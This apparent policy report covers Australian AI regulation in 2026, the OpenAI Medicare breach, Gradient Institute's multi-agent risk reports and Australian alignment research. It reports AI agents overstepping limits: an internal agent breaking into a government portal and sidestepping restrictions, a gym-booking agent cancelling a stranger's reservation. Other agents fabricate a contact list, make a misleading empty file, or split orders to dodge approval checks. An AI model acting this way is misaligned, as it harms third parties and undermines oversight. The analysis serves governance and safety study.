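Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, complained in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that the government's reply ignored two dangers, the misuse of powerful models and loss of control. Jay is right that the reply does not discuss loss of control. The criticism is less fair on misuse, because the reply mentions AI-enabled crime and a group of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology. But it does not explain how existing law would restrain the developer of a dangerous model.

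The Plan also did not give businesses the certainty they had asked for. Ministers had dropped the guardrails after Donald Trump returned to office, and in March 2026 Bello y Villarino and Fraser asked whether Australian policy would change again with the next American government. It changed sooner, in July 2026, when the Prime Minister announced the mandatory Australian Standards for AI.

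## The Medicare portal breach and the planned AI safety regulator

The Australian Standards for AI were mainly about data centres and copyright when Anthony Albanese announced them on 15 July 2026. Safety became central only after OpenAI admitted in September that one of its agents had broken into a government website. On 10 November Albanese promised six duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them, eleven months after his government shelved the mandatory guardrails.

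### The July speech

Albanese, in *AI in Australia's interests*, his speech at the University of Sydney, promised a single mandatory framework to replace the expectations for large data centres that the government had published in March. Companies building the next generation of large centres would have to:

- underwrite new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid
- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out
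- minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure.

The Standards would also set rules on where companies can build. Albanese said no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI unless the artist controls the use, including its price. The government had already ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining. Information Age noted that Albanese did not explain how artists would set a price.

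Safety received much less attention. Albanese did not mention testing frontier models, and said the government would not "try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk". The Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) lists the requirements for which the Standards would streamline compliance checks, with safety after energy and water. Ministers put consumer safety on a separate list of priorities later that month.

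Albanese argued that the world should have limited social media a decade ago and could still act in time on AI. He said Australia had bargaining power because AI companies need land, energy and computing power. This is a good argument for rules on data centres but a weaker one for safety rules, because a company can train a model in Texas and sell it to Australians over the internet.

He also created the Office of AI in his department to coordinate the design of the Standards. Until then, he said, the government had responded to AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector".

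Middleton (2026) reports in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* that some in Labor wanted minimal regulation and legal exemptions to attract frontier companies, while others wanted to put AI "in a box". State governments were competing for investment, and technology companies complained that policy was incoherent. Albanese took over the debate just before the party's national conference. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, told Middleton that safety and investment were "fused", because Australia would not get the benefits of AI without public confidence.

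Putting everything into one framework gave each side of the party something. It also means a dispute over copyright or water could delay the safety rules.

Kimberlee Weatherall, a University of Sydney law professor, was not surprised by the change, saying voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot". Sue Keay, who directs the University of New South Wales' AI institute, thought the speech was "very light on detail" about public investment. Belinda Dennett of the industry body Data Centres Australia said the detail would decide whether the laws attracted or deterred investment. They were responding to an investment policy. The Prime Minister's office did not yet know that an AI agent had broken into a government website 26 days earlier.

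### The breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that Services Australia runs, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

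The breach happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent had an ordinary research task and used unauthorised means to complete it, though nobody had told it to attack anything.

The direct damage was small. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or that it deleted data or kept a way back in. That is the company's own account, but The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government has since made the stolen information public. Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but said a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious.

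The delay caused more anger than the data.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the weakness four days later. The AI Safety Institute, the body best placed to ask why the agent behaved as it did, also heard nothing for nine days.

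If the law had required companies to report a breach within three days of discovering it, the government would have learned of this one about four weeks earlier, but still up to eight weeks after it happened. To eliminate the rest of the delay, companies would have to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in when it occurs.

OpenAI apologised in September for the breach and its slow response. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee on AI that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model misused the internet, according to Xinhua. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the breach also embarrassed the government, and that officials ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems.

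### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reviewed the incident with Services Australia, the Institute, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Some of these bodies had handled the incident, so they were partly reviewing their own work. On 10 November Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations but not its report, and suggested that this was for national security reasons. PM&C has since published the report.

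PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but describes the company's cooperation since then as constructive. It also criticises the government, which had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks. Officials were unsure whether a break-in by an AI agent was something new, so they did not consider the wider policy questions early.

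The published text of the report recommends replacing old technology and connecting fewer systems to the internet, and it predicts more incidents of this kind. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, nevertheless said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections".

The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but the first commits it only to "explore" sending officials to work at frontier AI companies, and the third only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety problems. Albanese went further the same day and promised that reporting would be compulsory.

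The most far-reaching ideas concern criminal law, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes two. One would apply criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other would create a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if an AI model it developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

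The second option would address the problem Good Ancestors had raised, that an agent can commit the prohibited act when no person has a guilty mind. Prosecutors would examine the company's precautions rather than look for someone who intended the break-in. In the Medicare case, they could point out that OpenAI ran the agent without its usual safeguards, and the company could reply that little harm resulted. Much would depend on how parliament defined "harm" and "reasonable steps".

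It remains unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Several Australian AI experts had called on the government to prosecute OpenAI. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had done nothing illegal. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

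### Six duties and a regulator

Jacqueline So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists what AI companies would have to do:

1. keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
2. identify and reduce major risks from their models
3. tell the government about cyber security incidents
4. allow independent assessment of their models
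5. publish and maintain a safety and security framework
6. adapt as technology and standards change.

The Institute would assess the models. The new regulator could impose penalties on companies that breach their duties, refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government quickly. The duties would become part of the legislation for the Australian Standards for AI, which Albanese had planned to bring to parliament early in 2027. On 1 December, Information Age still reported that Labor would introduce the safety law that year.

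The government has not yet specified the penalties, and the six duties leave other important choices for the bill:

- which companies and models count as frontier
- how quickly a company must report, and whether the clock starts when an incident happens or when the company discovers it
- whether the Institute must assess a model before its release, and what happens if the model fails
- who runs the regulator, and how independent it is of ministers.

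Defining an incident may be the hardest part. According to the New Indian Express, companies would have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Developers constantly see and correct such behaviour in training. If companies had to report every case, the regulator would get more reports than it could read, but a rule limited to cases that caused serious harm might not cover the Medicare breach. A rule based on unauthorised access to someone else's system would cover the breach and exclude routine failures in the laboratory.

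The new duties are deeper than the shelved guardrails but cover far fewer organisations.

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and users of high-risk AI, and developers of general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia |
| Security and risk management | Yes | Yes |
| Outside checks | Certification, perhaps by the developer itself | Independent assessment by the Institute |
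| Reporting incidents to government | Not among the ten | Yes |
| Telling people about AI decisions and letting them object | Yes | Not among the six |
| Enforcement | Undecided between three legal models | A dedicated regulator with penalties |

This narrower scope avoids much of what business disliked about the guardrails. A bank that uses AI to check loan applications would have had new paperwork under the 2024 guardrails, but would have none under these duties because it does not develop frontier models. For the same reason, the duties would not help a woman ranked unfairly by an ordinary recruitment app. She would still rely on existing law and on the privacy and online safety reforms that ministers are pursuing separately.

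### Responses to the announcement

The Australian Council of Trade Unions congratulated Albanese on "decisive action". Joseph Mitchell, its assistant secretary, said the breach showed that "we can't trust these large AI companies to do the right thing". The council also complains that employers are using AI to cut jobs and intensify work, but the duties do not cover those practices.

OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation and was examining the recommendations. Kwon had already told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. OpenAI could not easily oppose such a rule after apologising for a late report, so its position on independent testing and criminal liability will be a better indication of how much regulation it is willing to accept.

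Two Monash University researchers welcomed the duties but wanted further requirements, according to a university press release republished by The AIMN (*Monash experts*, 2026). Chetan Arora, who works on software requirements for AI agents, said reporting reveals a breach only after it has happened. He thinks OpenAI gave the agent a vague goal and no rule for when to stop, so it improvised when a website denied it access. Arora wants companies to document three things for every agent they deploy: what it may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. Under his proposal, an agent that was denied access would have to stop and report back. Companies would also have to justify in advance why a task needed autonomy before using an especially powerful agent.

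Under Arora's rule, the Medicare agent should have stopped when it failed to get data from the Institute of Health and Welfare, before it reached the portal. But a written limit only helps if the agent follows it, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that this agent had sidestepped restrictions. A company would therefore also need technical controls outside the agent that can block it, which the first of the six duties could require.

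Geoff Webb, the second Monash researcher, had defended technology-neutral law in 2025. He now called the measures "a welcome step in the right direction" and asked parliament to make clear that creators and deployers are legally responsible for what their systems do. The two positions are compatible, because a rule on responsibility can apply to any automated system.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, wanted the government to set skill requirements for people who assess models and investigate incidents. The Institute's budget is under A$9 million a year, and the new duties would make the testing it now does by agreement a standing obligation. If its funding stays the same, companies might have to submit models that nobody has time to examine properly.

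The duties include publishing safety frameworks, as Good Ancestors proposed in 2025, but none deals specifically with open-weight models, for which the charity wanted stronger safeguards. The government has gone further on incident reporting than the charity, which wanted to start with a small voluntary scheme.

Civil-liberties groups have more reason to be dissatisfied. The announcement includes versions of the AI safety law and regulator that Electronic Frontiers Australia wanted, but not the federal Human Rights Act or the pause on new deals with global AI companies that it also wanted.

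Labor has no majority in the Senate, so the bill will need votes from either the Coalition or the Greens. The Greens, who already backed binding duties on AI developers, seem more likely to press for a stronger bill than to block this one. In 2025 the Coalition did not want an AI Act, but its members have since joined Labor members in calling for safety checks on AI companies.

### The parliamentary committee

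The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which had to report by 30 November, wrote to Albanese in October. It proposed that independent experts work inside AI companies and that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. It also wanted the government to immediately review how it protects all its data.

The government's plan is milder on the first point. An expert inside a company could see an incident as it unfolded, whereas the Institute would assess a model and the regulator would wait for the company to report. The staff exchanges proposed by the rapid review could put Australians inside the laboratories, but they would have no duty to report what they saw.

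Critics questioned the committee's independence and rigour. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote that he was disappointed committee members had not asked Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reported that when Walsh appeared before the committee two weeks later, its deputy chair, Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions himself.

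The final report, which Dynamic Business covered on 24 November, supports the regulator Albanese had already announced. It also recommends a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, payment for creators whose work trains models, and earlier consultation with workers before employers introduce AI. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee wants frontier AI models to be trained in Australia, with conditions on the companies and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. Several technology executives called the report a solid start if the government acts on it, according to Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*.

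A permanent committee could call the minister and the regulator back every few months to ask what they had done. The 2024 inquiry could not do this. It reported once and then waited 16 months for a reply.

### Can Australia enforce the duties?

An Australian regulator can punish a foreign developer only if the company has something to lose in Australia. OpenAI has Australian customers and is involved in building a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney, so a regulator could fine it, and the government could refuse it contracts or permission to expand.

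A company that wants land and power has a reason to accept testing, which is the best argument for putting safety and data centres in the same law. For the same reason, the rapid review recommends encouraging frontier companies to do research and training in Australia "to maximise leverage". Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and she named copyright licensing as the first barrier to training models there.

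Her "only if" is too strong, since a company with paying customers in Australia can lose them whether or not it trains models there. Her solution of loosening copyright to attract training would also mean that Australia gives up one of the protections Albanese promised in July in order to enforce another. She did not mention this drawback in the remarks So reported.

Investment can strengthen a regulator, but it can also weaken one, because a minister will hesitate to penalise a company once it employs people at a data centre and pays for new power stations. The best time to set conditions is before construction, as Albanese argued in July, and the unions want the same approach to frontier training. But companies are already building data centres, and the bill will not reach parliament until 2027.

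A regulator also has to know when an incident has happened. Services Australia did not discover the Medicare breach itself, and OpenAI found it only by searching its own records. Large penalties for late reporting could discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. The law could avoid this by requiring companies to monitor for incidents and being more lenient with those that report promptly.

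Protecting whistleblowers would give the regulator a second source of information. On 18 November, Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a list of ten gaps in British AI regulation, including whistleblower protection, controls on how companies use models internally, and a power to stop dangerous activity. Internal use matters here because the Medicare agent was never on sale. The first of Australia's six duties should cover internal use, since that duty applies throughout development, but none of the six includes a power to stop a training run or withdraw a model.

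The duties would not reach a developer with no customers, staff or data centres in Australia. If its agent broke into the same portal, the developer could ignore the fine. A downloaded open-weight model is even harder to regulate, because the person running it may be impossible to find. The rapid review's advice to replace old systems and take unnecessary ones off the internet would probably protect Australians from these threats more than any regulator could.

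## Testing and assurance: the Gradient Institute

A duty to allow independent assessment of AI models is useful only if the assessors know how to test the models. The Gradient Institute, a research charity in Sydney, develops methods for finding faults in AI systems before they do damage. Its recent work is about interacting AI agents, which can fail as a group even if each one passes its own tests.

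Responsible AI means building and using AI in ways that are fair, transparent and safe, with a person or organisation accountable for the results. AI assurance is the narrower work of testing and documenting a system to show that it is safe enough for a stated use. Both differ from alignment research, which works on the goals an AI system pursues.

Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to settle small claims. Its responsible AI policy might let every customer appeal to a person. For assurance, its staff would run the agent on past claims and record how often it refused valid ones. If the agent had learned to refuse claims because that closed cases faster, an alignment researcher would look for a way to train a model that doesn't do this.

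An organisation can limit the damage an AI agent does without solving the alignment problem. In the Gradient report *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to control an agent's actions rather than its reasoning, for example by requiring a person's approval before it transfers money. They still recommend human oversight and monitoring, because the more freedom an agent has, the harder it is to list every harmful action in advance.

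### From fairness to AI agents

The insurer IAG, the University of Sydney and CSIRO's Data61 announced the Gradient Institute in December 2018 as a not-for-profit that would research the ethics of AI, according to the University of Sydney's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware artificial intelligence* (2018). It became an independent company two months later. The company is limited by guarantee, which means it has members instead of shareholders, and is a registered charity that can receive tax-deductible gifts.

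Both of the institute's leaders came from its founding organisations. Chief executive Bill Simpson-Young had been director of engineering and design at Data61. Chief scientist Tiberio Caetano had co-founded Ambiata, which IAG owned, according to BiotechDispatch's *Organisations unite to research 'ethical' AI*. The three founders shared the early funding, and the institute also worked on projects for governments in Australia and overseas, according to MINT Lab's *Gradient Institute*.

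Gradient first worked on fairness in machine learning. In Gradient Institute's *Data61 leads new 'ethical' artificial intelligence institute*, Simpson-Young said better-designed systems could avoid "the mistakes of the past" in fields such as recruitment. In press coverage collected in Gradient Institute's *Gradient in the News*, Ed Santow, then Human Rights Commissioner, warned organisations to fix biased AI systems or stop using them.

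General-purpose models broadened Gradient's work. A recruitment tool has one task, so a tester can check how it treats different groups of applicants, but nobody can list every use of a chatbot. In November 2023 the technology studio Cadent gave Gradient money for a doctoral student to spend three months studying the misuse of large language models, according to Scoop's *Gradient Institute Receives Donation From Cadent For AI Safety Research* (2023). By 2025 Gradient was helping with the international network's joint tests of AI agents and had written the first of two reports on groups of agents for the Australian government.

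### Six ways a group of agents can fail

The July 2025 report covers agents that a single organisation configures and controls. Even there, "a collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents", as Caetano told the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes and illustrate each with an invented case:

- Cascading reliability failures: one agent makes a mistake and the others build on it. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". Other agents then order materials for 105,000 units, rearrange the factory and book a fleet of trucks.
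- Communication failures: agents interpret the same message differently. An agent managing a power grid reports that a damaged substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. A publicity agent tells residents that power is back to normal, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.
- Monoculture collapse: agents built on the same model have the same blind spots. Five fraud-detection agents all miss a new scheme, and their agreement makes the system confident that the transactions are legitimate.
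- Conformity bias: agents agree with one another instead of checking. One member of a panel of planning agents argues for a social media campaign, and the rest drop better ideas, such as trade shows.
- Deficient theory of mind: an agent does not take account of what other agents know or are likely to do. When a product becomes fashionable, one agent orders huge quantities at the same time as another raises the price by 250%, which kills the demand.
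- Mixed motives: agents with different targets work against each other. One agent tries to keep shelves full and another tries to save cash. The second requires approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

These categories overlap. The pricing case, for example, could count as a communication failure, because one message between the two agents might have prevented it. In a second report, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treated shared models and conformity as two causes of one failure, which they call false consensus. The list is useful as prompts for someone assessing a system, but it would be a poor basis for statistics on which failures are most common.

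### Illustration: five agents in sequence

Suppose five agents work in sequence, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For all five to be right 95% of the time, each agent would have to be right about 99% of the time.

A manager who saw five separate scores of 95% could easily overestimate the system. The system's true score might be higher than 77% if later agents catch earlier errors, or lower if agents handle each other's output less well than clean test data. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment with a planning agent, an executing agent and a critic, in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

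### Illustration: three agents voting

Suppose three agents answer the same yes-or-no question, each is right 90% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the vote is right about 97% of the time. If their errors are identical, the vote is right only 90% of the time, and the two extra agents add expense and false confidence.

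If the five agents in the sequence made identical errors, the sequence would be entirely right 95% of the time instead of 77%. Whether an organisation should worry about using the same model everywhere therefore depends on whether its agents divide up a task or check each other.

The errors of real models are neither fully independent nor identical. In a study of more than 350 models that Reid and colleagues cite, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent. The 60% figure cannot be used to calculate the accuracy of a vote, because it does not measure how often both models are wrong.

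### What makes a test valid

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure and supports the conclusion people draw from it. Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity. If the manufacturer in their first example tested its forecasting agent on 200 charts, each kind would raise a different question:

- Content validity: do the charts include all the formats the agent will meet at work?
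- Criterion validity: do scores on the test predict errors in real forecasts?
- Construct validity: does the test measure chart reading, or can the agent find the numbers in the captions?
- External validity: will an agent that handles tidy test files also handle a real company's records?
- Consequential validity: what would happen if managers relied on a good score and the test was wrong?

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), wrongly attributes the six failures to "a lack of validity". Validity is a property of tests, and agents can fail however well someone has tested them.

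Because no single test is valid in every way, the authors recommend four stages that gradually increase the possible harm:

1. Simulation: the agents work in a simplified virtual environment, where testers can cut off communication or add a faulty agent.
2. Sandbox: the agents work under realistic conditions but in complete isolation.
3. Pilot: the agents do real work on a small scale, with additional safety controls and closer human oversight.
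4. Full deployment: staff monitor the agents for known failures and keep looking for unknown ones.

If results from a later stage contradict those from an earlier one, the organisation should investigate before continuing. The authors point out that even a successful pilot can mislead, because close supervision may hide problems that appear once there is less of it.

They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor. If 1% of simulated runs fail and the testers choose a factor of five, the organisation should plan for 5%. The report does not explain how to choose the factor, except that it should be larger for less trustworthy simulations. The method is also no help when no simulated runs fail, because five times zero is zero. Even 300 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For rare failures, the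 report recommends red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.

The sandbox stage protects outsiders only if the isolation works. As the Medicare breach showed, an agent that a company runs only internally can still harm outsiders if it has internet access. According to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*, agents in frontier laboratories that were each meant to work alone found one another and began cooperating without being explicitly told to. A tester who assumed there was only one agent would not have looked for failures involving groups of agents.

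### Agents from different organisations

The second report, released on 10 August 2026, was the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute, which commissioned it. Reid and colleagues extend the analysis to agents that interact with those of customers, suppliers and strangers. They classify these multi-agent systems by how much governance the agents share.

| Governance | Example | Possible failure | Who can act |
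|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation controls every agent | An internal IT help desk | An error spreads from agent to agent | The organisation |
| Several organisations accept shared rules | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | Agents keep prices high without instructions to do so | Each seller for its own agent, and the marketplace for rules and monitoring |
| No common authority | Agents using tools from a public registry | A compromised tool passes hidden instructions to many agents | Each organisation for its own agent, with collective action for the rest |

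For each failure, the authors list the conditions that make it more likely and the controls that could help. Some controls prevent the failure, some detect it and limit the damage, and others, such as shared logs, make the other controls possible. The authors use "assurance activity" to mean a check on whether the controls work, which is narrower than the usual meaning of AI assurance.

One of their examples shows how a company can lose control of a problem that began inside it. The company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its limit only when negotiations began, agrees to a price above the new limit. The company could have prevented this by making the agent seek confirmation before closing the deal. Once another company has accepted, the buyer needs the marketplace to offer a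 cooling-off period or settle the dispute.

Price collusion is harder to prevent because the sellers benefit from it. Pricing agents can each learn that rivals match price cuts and follow price rises, and settle on high prices without exchanging messages. The report cites evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after they adopted pricing algorithms, though these did not use language models. The report proposes that the marketplace monitor prices and suspend agents that appear to collude. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale may also gain from high prices and have little reason to act, so a competition regulator might have to step in.

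On the open internet, there may be nobody with the authority to set rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) gives the example of a Sybil attack, in which one agent registers many identities that vouch for each other and so earns a false reputation. One possible control is to limit each person to a single root credential, but no company can introduce that alone. In the meantime, a company can restrict its agents to narrow tasks or join others in adopting voluntary standards.

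Officials can use the report much like a technical gap analysis. It identifies risks that companies cannot control alone, but does not assess whether existing law covers them.

### What the reports show without experiments

For both reports, the researchers drew on published studies and hypothetical cases rather than new experiments, and for the second they also consulted companies. Researchers can use this approach to show that a failure is possible, explain how it would happen and suggest where to look for it, but not to measure how often it happens or how much a control reduces it. An organisation needs those measurements before deciding what to spend.

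A real case in the second report illustrates the difference. In AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies shared a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 told Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a name that suggested the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the contents, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

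The case is good evidence that an error can spread through shared files without any agent sending a message. It also counts against relying on a mix of models, one of the controls the report recommends, because these agents already ran on models from different companies. Reid and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that mixing models can weaken a cascade without preventing it, but a single case is not enough to estimate by how much.

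Some of the cited studies measure failure rates, but often with models that are now old, so the rates may have fallen. The arguments about incentives should hold for longer. For example, a more capable pricing agent would make fewer arithmetic mistakes but might be better at keeping prices high.

As of mid-2026, the companies that Gradient consulted, including marketplaces, insurers and startups, rarely connected agents on purpose. Many of the failures in the second report are therefore predictions about systems that few organisations have built. Data on failures is also scarce because companies have reputational reasons to keep them quiet. The government's planned reporting duty would help only a little because it covers frontier AI companies, and many of these failures would happen inside ordinary businesses that use their models.

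Experiments could answer some of the open questions. The authors consider structured handoffs one of the most valuable controls. In a structured handoff, agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text. A team could test this control by running the same ordering system with forms and with free text, using current models, and counting the mistakes in each version.

### Who pays for the work

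The industry department commissioned and funded both reports. A department can influence research by helping to choose its subject and scope, even if it does not change the conclusions. The second report identifies gaps that neither companies nor voluntary groups can close, but it makes no policy recommendations. This omission suited a government that had shelved binding rules on AI, though nothing in the report suggests that the department asked for it.

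There is some evidence that the work is independent of government. Reid and colleagues state that the framework, analysis and conclusions are their own, and Gradient owns the copyright. Their reviewers included Kimberlee Weatherall, who has questioned whether the government gives its AI Safety Institute enough money. The first report also contains a warning that governments may not welcome: if a whole government standardised on one agent model, a single flaw could affect all of it.

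Gradient's other supporters matter too. IAG called Gradient's independent not-for-profit structure "critical" in CSIRO's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware Artificial Intelligence*, but it also hoped to be an early user of Gradient's tools. Simpson-Young said in Scoop's *Research Identifies Emerging Risks When Businesses Deploy Multiple AI Agents* that the answer "isn't about avoiding this technology". A charity that relies on organisations eager to use AI may find it easier to explain how to use agents safely than to ask whether to use them. The second report sometimes raises that question, and suggests checking whether a simpler automated process would work.

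Harmony Intelligence, the model-testing startup that argued for an AI safety institute at the 2024 Senate inquiry, is a commercial counterpart to Gradient. It could win business if an institute increased demand for testing. Commercial testers can face the same conflict as auditors, because a tester chosen and paid by a developer may lose its next contract if it writes a harsh report. If the AI Safety Institute hired outside firms to help assess frontier models, developers would have less influence over the testers, but the testers would depend on the same department that pays for Gradient's reports.

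## Alignment and normative research in universities and CSIRO

Gradient's controls limit what an AI agent can do. Other researchers in Australia study how an agent comes to pursue one goal rather than another, and what it should do when people want different things from it. Two of the most prominent, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and the philosopher Seth Lazar, have left their Australian universities since the start of 2025.

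### Two questions about a gym booking

In 2026 an Australian asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. CSIRO's *The decades‑old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality* (2026), an article by Liming Zhu, one of its research directors, recounts what followed. The gym's software displayed booking limits that it did not enforce, so the agent booked further ahead than members were supposed to. When the user asked to move up a waitlist, the agent cancelled a stranger's reservation. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), this was Australia's first reported case of an agent exploiting a live system on its own initiative during a routine task. (The Medicare breach had already happened but was not yet public.)

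Alignment researchers study why an AI agent does something its user did not request, and how to train one that would not. Normative AI research is philosophical work on what AI systems should do, what makes their power legitimate and whose values they should follow. These questions remain even when the user is happy with what the agent did. Weatherall describes alignment as making AI systems act in line with their users' values and goals. By that definition, an agent that steals someone's place for a selfish user is perfectly aligned, even though it has wronged the person who lost the place.

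A developer needs answers to both questions. A rule against cancelling other people's bookings has no effect unless training produces an agent that follows it, and a reliable training method could equally produce agents that harm other people to serve their users.

### Singular learning theory and the learning coefficient

Murfet was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne when he helped found Timaeus, an alignment research nonprofit, in October 2023. Its researchers work on developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure forms during training. They rely on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry.

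Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. Very different solutions can have the same loss. For example, if a booking agent were trained in a simulator where nobody can cancel another person's reservation, an agent that had learned to book places fairly would earn the same score as one that had learned to get a place by any means. *Embryology of AI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Murfet and his co-founder Jesse Hoogland, gives the theory's premise that the training data determines the geometry of the loss. That geometry affects which solution a model learns.

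The theory's main quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of parameter settings near a solution with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, and such a solution is simple in the theory's sense.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with two parameters, u and v, and a loss of (u + v)². The loss is zero whenever u and v cancel out, as 3 and −3 do. The settings with a loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If the loss were u² + v², it would be zero only when both parameters were 0, the settings with a loss below ε would form a disc with an area of πε, and λ would be 1. Making ε a hundred times smaller reduces the strip to a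 tenth of its area and the disc to a hundredth. Both models have two parameters, but in the first the data determine only their sum.

The coefficient matters because, as *Patterning* (2026) explains, Bayesian inference favours simpler solutions, with λ as the measure of simplicity. In Bayesian inference, each possible solution gains or loses probability as data arrive. For a solution with average loss L after n training examples, the quantity nL + λ log n decides the contest, and the lower total wins. Leaving out smaller terms, a solution with λ = ½ competes with one with λ = 1 as follows:

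- If their losses are equal, the simpler solution is 100 times as probable after 10,000 examples.
- If the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.001 per example, the simpler one is still about 12 times as probable after 1,000 examples. After 10,000, the complex one is about 220 times as probable.

The theory therefore predicts that a learner can switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more accurate one. If researchers could predict such a switch, they might be able to influence it. *Patterning* works toward this by using measurements that connect training data to a model's internal structure, with the coefficient as one of its targets.

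A simple goal can still be unsafe, though. "Get a place by any means" may well be simpler than "book fairly", because it has no exceptions. If the company knew that, it would at least know to add training cases in which the agent could cheat and would lose points for it.

The theory also differs from practice because the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner that weighs all parameter settings at once, whereas companies train models by gradient descent, which follows a single path of small adjustments. Only experiments can settle whether the theory applies to real models. At the end of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had verified key predictions in its papers, and that it had scaled its techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability".

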